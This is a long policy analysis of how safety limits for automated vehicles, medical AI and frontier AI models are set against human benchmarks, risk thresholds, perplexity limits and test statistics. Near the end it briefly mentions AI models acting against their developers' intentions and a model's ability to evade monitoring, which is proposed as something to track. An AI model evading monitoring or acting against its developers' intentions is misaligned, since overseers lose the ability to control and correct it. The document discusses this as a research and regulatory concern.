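The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, objected to this arrangement when the Commission consulted on the rule. It understood that approval authorities would check each manufacturer's criteria, but thought regulators should, as a matter of principle, set acceptable safety levels and leave manufacturers to show they comply. Otherwise, two companies could apply for the same kind of taxi service with different ideas of how safe a taxi has to be.

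ETSC also wanted the level to be higher than present safety, arguing that automated driving should help meet Europe's targets and not merely preserve the status quo. It asked for recent data specific to the service and the place. A manufacturer that judged automated parking by decades-old national figures for all sorts of vehicles might make car parks more dangerous while appearing to meet a human benchmark. ETSC wanted serious injuries counted along with deaths. It also wanted outsiders to be able to collect the cars' safety data directly, and cited "Dieselgate", the scandal in which carmakers cheated in emissions tests. The final rule still lets manufacturers define the criteria.

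The EU has since moved closer to ETSC's view for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself between a drop-off point and a parking space. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed requirements for this use to prepare for sales in unlimited numbers. Until then, the EU had capped driverless vehicles at 1,500 registrations per type a year. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the parking tests. The car may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, cutting in or crossing. This standard is absolute and makes no allowance for the scrapes that human drivers have in car parks. The general rule, with the manufacturer's own criteria, still applies alongside it.

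### The UN's careful and competent driver

The first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles measure them against a careful driver rather than an average one. A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They are a Global Technical Regulation, GTR No. 26, and a parallel text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Both cover systems that do all the driving, including those that can ask a person to resume control, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Simpler aids such as adaptive cruise control fall under other rules.

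The central standard, quoted in the British consultation, requires a driverless vehicle to be no more dangerous than one driven by a "competent and careful" person. The regulations give no crash rate for such a driver. They require a safety case and an audited safety management system, and manufacturers must monitor their vehicles on the road and report what happens. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

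Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) started a six-month objection period on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. It would take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. That many objections seem unlikely, since UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the EU, Japan, Britain, the United States, China and Canada among the supporters.

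Manufacturers still need to know what a competent and careful driver is. A revised draft of UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the phrase a "general concept" and asks each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept, with allowance for national differences. A manufacturer might model a reference driver and compare the vehicle with it, or list the behaviours of a careful driver and check that the vehicle shows them. The draft does not presume that either approach is better, and manufacturers may combine them.

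The two approaches can disagree about the same car. Suppose that a child steps into the road 15 metres ahead, outside a school. The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate),

with speed in metres per second. Assume that every vehicle brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, and that a person takes one second to react and the driverless car a fifth of a second:

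| | Speed | Distance needed to stop | What happens at 15 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference driver | 50 km/h | 27.7 m | Hits the child at 48 km/h |
| Driverless car | 50 km/h | 16.6 m | Hits the child at 17 km/h |
| Driver who slowed down for the school | 30 km/h | 13.3 m | Stops in time |

A manufacturer that gives its reference driver the same speed as its car will find that the car does far better than a human. A driving examiner would say that a careful person would have been driving slower than 50. The result depends on how much of a careful driver's caution the manufacturer builds into the model, and the UN text leaves that to the manufacturer, subject to the authority's review.

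UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) scheduled a refined version of the guidance to go to a working party in September 2026. The forum's experts also plan at least two rounds of amendments to the regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so the phrase may become more precise as authorities gain experience with it.

### How Britain weighed the choices

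Britain has debated how safe self-driving cars should be compared with human drivers for longer than most countries. In 2022 its Law Commissions, official bodies that recommend legal reforms, proposed three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. The second would be very strict about crashes the car causes but would not credit the car for avoiding crashes that someone else would have caused. Everyone who responded wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that, and the Commissions left the choice to ministers.

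The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and for roads that are safer with the vehicles than without them. The June 2026 consultation proposed setting the standard at the careful and competent level and no higher. The Department for Transport considers this already stricter than the average, because the average includes drivers who are skilled but careless and others who are drunk or distracted.

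Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought that the standard of a careful driver was too low for machines that never tire. The department gave three reasons for not setting a higher one. First, nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured. Second, when people described what a better-than-careful driver would do, they mostly listed things that careful drivers already do. Third, a British rule stricter than the UN's might delay vehicles that could save lives. The third reason holds only if the vehicles will be safer than the driving they replace.

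Respondents had also suggested numerical targets, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to the safest few per cent of them. The department left numerical targets out of the draft. It objected that British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Crash rates also vary between types of road, and problems with some police forces' records make local comparisons unreliable. A minister deciding whether to authorise a new vehicle would have no crash statistics for it. Like Ofcom's, these objections are to the limits of the available evidence more than to the use of numerical targets.

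The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour an examiner could observe, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and acting predictably around other road users. In workshops that the department commissioned, members of the public naturally described careful driving in terms of behaviour and rarely used statistics. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for cars that keep themselves in lane. It would define a careful driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, a standard most motorists do not meet.

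A standard based on behaviour has a practical advantage over a crash rate, because a regulator can apply it to a single event. If a car runs into a cyclist, an investigator can ask whether a careful driver would have left more room. The fleet's crash rate would not answer that question or settle who was at fault. The department also assumes that a fleet of cars that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers, but a car could pass every test and still have a rare fault that no examiner triggered. Ministers will have to check the assumption against real crashes, and the Act requires them to publish an assessment of the vehicles' performance every year.

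One of the ten principles addresses the problem that an overall comparison can hide increased harm to one group. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers injure 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians, while driverless cars injure 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total injuries fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrians are worse off. Under the draft, vehicles should improve safety for all and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to one group.

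### What driverless fleets have shown

The best evidence that a machine can beat human drivers on the road comes from Waymo, an American company that runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. The British consultation summarises peer-reviewed research by the company itself, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. A separate study of insurance claims used data that Waymo supplied:

| Measure | Miles driven | Reduction compared with human drivers |
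|---|---|---|
| Crashes with serious injuries | 56.7 million | 85% |
| Crashes that injured pedestrians | 56.7 million | 92% |
| Crashes that injured cyclists | 56.7 million | 82% |
| Crashes that injured motorcyclists | 56.7 million | 82% |
| Insurance claims for injuries | 25.3 million | 92% |
| Insurance claims for property damage | 25.3 million | 88% |

The differences are very large, and they hold for people outside the car too. The insurance figures are a useful check because people who want compensation have a reason to report crashes the police might never hear about. But Waymo conducted one study and provided data for the other, and according to the consultation, the results may not carry over to other companies or to British roads.

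The consultation gives the percentages without confidence intervals, which matter most for the serious crashes because there are so few. Suppose human drivers would have had 13 serious crashes over the same miles and the driverless cars had 2. That 85% difference would be clear evidence of a reduction, but with only 2 events the true reduction could be anywhere from about 44% to 98%, at 95% confidence. Deaths are rarer still. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 56.7 million miles takes under 3 million hours. A fleet exactly at the EU's indicative figure would average about 0.3 deaths in that time, so even zero deaths would not show that a fleet met the figure.

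A fair comparison also has to match driving conditions. A fleet that works only in cities should be compared with city drivers, who crash more often per mile than drivers on motorways. If the fleet does not operate in snow, the human figures should leave out snowy days. Britain's draft principles include this kind of matching and limit the human benchmark to sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers. Waymo's results, as presented in the consultation, suggest an improvement on the average driver, which is an easier benchmark.

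Still, an advantage this large would probably hold under a different benchmark. In the invented table above, drivers overall had 10 serious crashes per 100 million kilometres. A fleet with 85% fewer would have 1.5, which is 75% below the careful drivers' 6 and well below the 4 of careful drivers in the newest cars. The choice of benchmark changes the outcome mainly for systems that are slightly better or worse than people.

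### Better than doctors and still often wrong

Medicine has good comparisons too, and they show how much a relative standard can leave out. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual practice of two radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

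Screening with AI would miss 195 of every 1,000 cancers, compared with 262 without it, so it would meet any human benchmark. But a regulator who knew only that screening with AI misses fewer cancers wouldn't know whether it misses one in five or one in 500.

The benchmark also changes once hospitals adopt the better method. Suppose another company offers software that reads the images alone and finds 77% of cancers. It beats two unaided radiologists, so a law that used them as the benchmark would allow it. A hospital that switched from radiologists with AI to this software would miss 35 more of every 1,000 cancers. A benchmark based on current practice, including the tools clinicians now use, would exclude the software. But that benchmark would have to be updated whenever practice improved, and a product that passed one year might fail the next without having changed.

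The gap between relative and absolute performance is wider in a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

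The system was therefore wrong in 17% of the very hard cases, or about one in six. A regulator with a fixed limit of, say, 5% wrong diagnoses would reject it. That would be a bad decision for a patient whose only alternative was one of those physicians, who were wrong in 64% of the same cases. A human benchmark would allow the system for this patient. It would also let a company present the system as fit to diagnose on its own, though few people would be content with a one in six chance of error if they could get a second opinion.

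The two scores also don't show which patients would gain or lose from a switch to the system. The system's 17 failures in every 100 very hard cases might all be cases that the physicians also got wrong, in which case nobody would be worse off. Or all 17 could be among the 36 that the physicians got right, and then 17 patients would get a wrong diagnosis because of the switch. A regulator would need the results case by case, and if the physicians and the system failed on different cases, it might do better to require them to work together.

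The choice of which humans to compare AI against matters as much in medicine as it does in driving. A generalist with a case this hard could normally consult a specialist, so a physician working alone is easier to outperform than a hospital.

The Swedish and Microsoft researchers had to measure the clinicians as well as the AI. Road safety is unusual in having national records of how often people fail. For most other work, a regulator would have to pay to measure human performance before it could hold a product to that standard. For some of the dangers that worry governments most, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, no ordinary human service has a failure rate that could serve as the benchmark.

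## The case for using risk numbers to set other limits on frontier AI

A company deciding whether to release a frontier model can test what the model can do, but it can't count the deaths the model would cause. Koessler and colleagues propose using a limit on risk to help choose capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Someone, preferably a regulator, would define how much risk is too much. Companies would then base most decisions on the capability thresholds until risk estimates become more reliable.

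At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could base on capabilities, risk estimates or other measures. The companies that published policies mostly chose capabilities. Koessler and colleagues complained that these companies considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm but largely ignored how likely that was. Without a risk estimate, nobody can tell whether a threshold chosen this way is too lax or too strict. It may be too strict, for example, because the people who would misuse the model can't get access to it.

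### From a tolerable risk to a safeguard

The link between the risk figure and the capability threshold is a **risk model**, a map of the ways in which a model's abilities, the theft of the model or other causes could lead to harm. Suppose a government worries that criminals will use AI to shut down a regional electricity grid in winter, which would kill about 100 people. With invented numbers throughout, the chain might run like this:

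1. **Risk tolerance.** The government decides that a single AI model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of such an attack.
2. **Scenario.** Criminals get access to the model, persuade it to help, break into the grid operator's network and cut the power.
3. **Probability.** Intelligence agencies expect 10 groups a year to use the model for this if nothing stops them. The added yearly risk is then roughly 10 × the increase in each group's chance of success, so that increase must not exceed 1 in 10,000.
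4. **Capability threshold.** Testers measure how much of a simulated grid attack the model can complete unaided. Experts judge that a model completing 50% of it would raise a group's chance of success by 1 in 10,000, so the threshold is 50%.
5. **Safeguard.** Above 50%, the developer has to stop enough of the groups to bring the risk back to 1 in 1,000.

| Share of the simulated attack completed | Increase in each group's chance of success | Added yearly risk without safeguards | Share of groups that safeguards must stop |
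|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10 | 99% |

Once the government has done this work, the developer only needs to run the simulated attack and test its safeguards. It doesn't have to estimate the number of criminal groups before every release.

But an error in any estimate carries through to the final limits. If 100 groups a year would use the model, not the 10 assumed, a model that completes 50% of the attack adds a yearly risk of 1 in 100, ten times what the government meant to accept. The threshold should have been 20%, and a model that completes 80% needs safeguards that stop 99% of groups instead of 90%. A developer could follow the original policy perfectly and never learn that it was wrong. If the experts had instead overestimated the model's help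 tenfold, the developer would needlessly restrict a tool that grid operators could use to find weaknesses in their own systems.

Errors in these estimates can also multiply. Suppose the number of groups, how much the model helps them and the share of groups that get past the safeguards could each be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction. At worst, the final figure would be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Independent errors partly cancel, so a factor of about 50 would be more typical, but experts who share an assumption will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

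A risk tolerance needs to specify the period and the scenarios it covers. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 12-month limit would fit a company's planning cycle but miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total. By contrast, if the government in the grid example later added attacks on water supplies to the same 1 in 1,000 limit, it would be tightening the limit on grid attacks without saying so.

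For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would limit the risk that a model adds. They would state this added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The right baseline is less clear. If it includes competitors' models, a company can argue that its own model adds almost nothing because criminals would get the same help elsewhere. Every company could make that argument, and the total risk would then have no limit.

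### What the risk figure adds

Capability thresholds set without a risk figure can be strict about one danger and lax about another. A company's threshold for hacking might correspond to 10 expected deaths a year and its threshold for persuasion to 1,000, and nobody would notice, because the two tests use different units. Koessler and colleagues argue that a common unit, such as expected deaths or economic damage, would let companies spend their safety budgets more consistently. They concede that risk estimates would achieve this even without thresholds.

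The stronger argument for a threshold is the one Levy and Perl make for failure rates, that a company that has to accept a limit in advance can't justify whatever figure it later finds, so the estimate has to lead to a decision. However, Koessler and colleagues give up part of this benefit by recommending that the estimate only inform decisions. A company that exceeds the limit could still release the model, citing the model's benefits or doubts about the estimate. To make this harder, they suggest that exceeding the limit could oblige the company to commission further outside tests or to notify its board or a regulator, either of which might have a veto.

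A risk threshold also lets developers choose their safeguards. The developer in the grid example could screen its customers, train the model to refuse, or give grid operators early access so they can repair their networks. A law that required a specific filter might be out of date within a year. But under a risk threshold, the regulator has to check each company's estimate, and may need to produce its own, because companies have an incentive to report low ones.

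The main argument against this approach is that the risk estimates are poor. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst events are rare. Knowledge is also split, since companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about terrorists and weaknesses in public infrastructure. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each step of an attack, so that nobody can steer the overall estimate. This guards against bias, but the overall estimate will still be poor if the assessors know too little about any of the steps.

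Capability thresholds still rely on judgements about probability. Anyone who decides that safeguards become necessary when a model can complete 50% of a simulated attack has made such a judgement, even if they never wrote it down. The poor quality of the estimates is a good reason not to treat the resulting threshold as precise, but a weaker reason to skip the calculation.

Critics also object that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has too many uses for its maker to foresee or answer for. Koessler and colleagues partly accept this and would limit the thresholds to scenarios in which a single event does large-scale harm and no other company comes between the developer and the harm. This narrower scope makes the task more manageable but leaves out the everyday errors of general-purpose assistants.

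People also disagree about what risk is acceptable, and copying another industry's limit doesn't settle it. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances sets the highest acceptable yearly probability at 1 in 10,000. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels sets it at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times as strict. Shipping regulators tried to be more systematic by calculating aviation's economic benefit per death and applying the same ratio to ships. But they measured the benefit by company revenue, which would miss much of what AI might contribute to science. Koessler and colleagues make the strong reply that companies already decide what risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, without telling anyone what they decided.

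### What experts think

Researchers have asked a broad group of experts about these proposals. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, of whom 166 took part in autumn 2024. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some questions:

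| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| There is a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds from other industries may not suit AI | 0.82 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
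| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |

The experts were lukewarm about numerical thresholds. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative, the largest neutral share for any statement in the survey. They gave an average rating of exactly zero to a strict rule against releasing any model that exceeds a risk threshold.

The surveyed experts also preferred using risk thresholds directly in release decisions over using them to set capability thresholds, the use that Koessler and colleagues put first. Experts from companies rated basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds at −0.08 on average, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. The survey had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea, so it can't settle that issue. Schuett also co-wrote the proposal by Koessler and colleagues, and the survey team acknowledges that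 the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Britain's AI Security Institute discussed the comparison with older industries at a workshop during the AI Action Summit. According to the OECD's account, participants, including some from the nuclear and aviation industries, urged caution about the analogy, saying that frontier AI is new, keeps changing, has few recorded incidents and has no single purpose. Other participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

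The American nuclear regulator adopted its safety goals after only a few decades of commercial operation, and uses them much as Koessler and colleagues want to use risk thresholds for AI. But a reactor has one purpose and a fixed design, so analysts could list the ways its core might overheat. Several participants also worried about converting one kind of threshold into another. In the grid example, that means showing that completing half of a simulated attack corresponds to a 1 in 10,000 increase in a real group's chance of success, and no nuclear or aviation data can help with that.

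### Should companies state a tolerance now?

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) that every company should state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. The company would then pair each measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, if a model reached a certain score on a hacking test, its safeguards would have to reach a certain score too. The company would have to show that each pair keeps the remaining risk below the stated maximum, and stop development or release if it could not reach the required protection.

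They give two reasons for stating the figure. Without it, a company still sets a tolerance through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine it. A stated figure also lets outsiders see when a company lowers its standards, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, whereas a move from "severe" to "unacceptable" risk could mean almost anything.

Neither reason requires the company's risk estimates to be accurate. A company can say it would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster without being able to tell whether its model exceeds that. The disagreement with Koessler and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks, since they also encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds. The disagreement is mainly about how much should depend on the result. SaferAI's approach would have a company stop work when it can't show that its risk is within its tolerance.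 When risk estimates can be off by a factor of 50 or more, that decision would often rest on guesswork.

Some companies have published parts of a risk model. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with describing concrete threat scenarios, and xAI with listing five steps someone might take to develop a biological or chemical weapon with AI. NVIDIA scores risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and how easily someone could observe the problem, but doesn't appear to connect the scores to scenarios. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms in words, from low to very high. No company had published a probability for any of its scenarios, so outsiders could not have repeated the grid calculation with real figures.

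### What company frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues assessed the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria came from an approach that SaferAI had itself helped develop, so a low score partly reflects a different idea of what a framework is for. The assessment also covered only written commitments, and a company may do more than it writes down.

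None of the 12 companies stated a tolerance that combined severity with probability. Several did publish numbers of other kinds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the 2025 frameworks for its index of company safety and found two numerical limits at xAI:

| Company | Published figure | What it limits or defines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Size of a severe harm |
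| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | Size of a harm from misuse |
| OpenAI | A generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Ability to speed up AI research |
| xAI | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions answered | Failures on a test |
| xAI | Dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test of honesty | Failures on a test |

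The last two are failure-rate targets in the ordinary sense. The model is supposed to refuse the restricted questions, so its failure rate is the share of those questions in the test that it answers. These targets also show that a failure rate means little without the rest of the chain. If a model answered 1 restricted question in 20 at random, someone who asked for the same information in 20 different ways would have a 64% chance of getting it at least once. Real refusals aren't random, so the chance could be much higher or lower. The limit on dishonesty would allow a model that was dishonest in 49% of cases. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI tied neither limit to a threat scenario or a particular safeguard.

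Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons-related abilities, and kept a list of worrying abilities that it shared only with selected organisations. Google DeepMind chose not to set criteria for accepting risk under its thresholds for misaligned models, because it regarded those thresholds as exploratory.

Some companies also measured their own risk relative to their competitors'. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI had a similar clause. Koessler and colleagues had warned about this use of the baseline the year before. A fixed tolerance for the total risk would rule out this practice, but a single company can't enforce one on its rivals.

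### What the EU and California require

Companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a company that signs must set clear, measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each large-scale risk it identifies. It must also explain how the thresholds guide its decisions and why they keep people safe, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty and for safeguards that might fail.

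This is close to the position of Koessler and colleagues, but without their starting point. A company can measure a model's score on a hacking test, so it can comply with capability thresholds without ever stating a probability of harm. The duty to justify the thresholds gives regulators an opportunity to ask for one. In the grid example, a developer could say that it chose 50% because a model with that score is no better than existing hacking tools, and the regulator would have to decide whether that reason was good enough.

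California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as expert help with a weapon of mass destruction. Developers choose their own thresholds for identifying models that could pose such a risk.

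The figures of 50 people and $1 billion don't by themselves limit how often incidents of that size may happen. Suppose one model would contribute to an incident with 60 deaths about once in 10 years, and another about once in 10 million years. The expected toll is 6 deaths a year for the first model and 6 deaths every million years for the second.

However, the incident is the same size in both cases. They differ only in the word "material", and the law attaches no probability to that word. The harm sizes published by OpenAI and xAI also have no probability attached.

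Adding a probability to these definitions would make them risk thresholds, but not failure-rate targets, because they would not count failures per unit of use. A definition based on the size of one incident also leaves out harm that builds up gradually. For example, a model that contributed to 1,000 deaths, each in a separate incident, would not reach California's figure of 50 deaths in a single incident.

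### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits based on capability, with no estimate of harm. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested that developers agree on "common limits" based partly on **perplexity**, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would stay within the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI does. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

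A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its **loss** is the average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next), and

perplexity = e^loss.

A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki expects major new abilities as the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, falls to between 0.68 and 0.7. Perplexity is then about 2, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

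Perplexity is useful because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows which abilities to test for. A hacking test can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of, but a general measure of progress might at least show that such a danger is more likely. However, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two executives behind the proposal didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

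The measure also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 182. Their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, so only the second would break a minimum of 0.6. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this if both companies used the same passage.

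Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought a perplexity limit would be useful but not as good as other ways of slowing development. They noted that Pachocki had already acknowledged several difficulties, including comparing companies and the lack of a direct link to practical safety tests. They added that developers could game the measure, since a model that never used the letter Z, for example, would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable. They still thought a concrete measure was harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

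Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well.

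*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower, at 137 compared with 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Kaplan also objects that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no effort, without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions, and cites evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, limiting only pretraining could increase risk.

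Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is much closer to the danger that OpenAI wants to prevent, because a developer can't control a model it can't monitor. Companies would still have to decide what score on a test of this ability is too high. Koessler and colleagues would have them start from an acceptable probability of losing control, but neither OpenAI's proposal nor Kaplan's reply gives one.

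## Whether testing can show that a failure rate is low enough

The lower the limit on failures, the longer a developer has to test a system to show that it meets the limit. Showing that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 decisions takes about 3,000 test cases. For aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours, it would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on a single machine. Researchers have found ways to test less, but each depends on an assumption, and for very low limits the assumption matters more than the test results.

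### How much testing a limit requires

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and no trial affects another. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

To show that a system fails less than once in N trials, a developer therefore needs about 3N trials without a failure. For a limit of one failure in 10 million hours, that means 30 million hours without a failure. Ten thousand copies running day and night would finish in about four months, but they would need 34 years to run the 3 billion hours that aviation's figure requires.

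Testing could show that Utah's prescription tool meets the hypothetical limit of one missed interaction in 1,000 approvals. Physicians check every renewal for the first 1,250 patients. If each patient had one approved renewal and the physicians found no missed interactions, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 ÷ 1,250, or 0.24%, which is more than twice the limit. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 cases with no misses, and the monthly checks afterwards would eventually supply the other 1,750.

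A single failure raises the requirement by more than half:

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound after n trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 4,700 |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ n | 7,800 |
| 10 | 17.0 ÷ n | 17,000 |

These figures hold only if the tester fixes the number of trials beforehand. A developer who extends the test after each failure until the result looks good enough gives a bad system extra chances to pass. Repeating the whole test has the same effect. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of a clean run, so a company that tested 14 such versions would have about an even chance of at least one passing. Levy and Perl would let developers retrain a failed system and test it again, so a regulator who adopted their method would need a rule about retries.

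Systems that meet the limit can also fail the test. One with half the permitted failure rate would average 1.5 failures in 3,000 trials and would have only a 22% chance of none. A system would need a true failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit to have a 95% chance of no failures.

The test cases also have to resemble real use and differ from one another. Three thousand rewordings of the same ten questions may provide little more evidence than ten trials.

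### Why engineers stopped trying to test for one in a billion

Two papers from the early 1990s applied this arithmetic to the most critical software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a computer allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, one copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

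Developers usually fix the faults they find, so Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, asked whether a tester could extrapolate from the drop in failure rate as faults are repaired. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But a tester running ten inputs a second would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault.

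Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the system's expected time to its next failure. After 130, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

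A repair can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini wanted a long period without failures after the last repair. This concern applies at least as strongly to neural networks, because retraining one to correct a mistake can change its answers to unrelated inputs.

They also worked out what a clean record predicts. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure,

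probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

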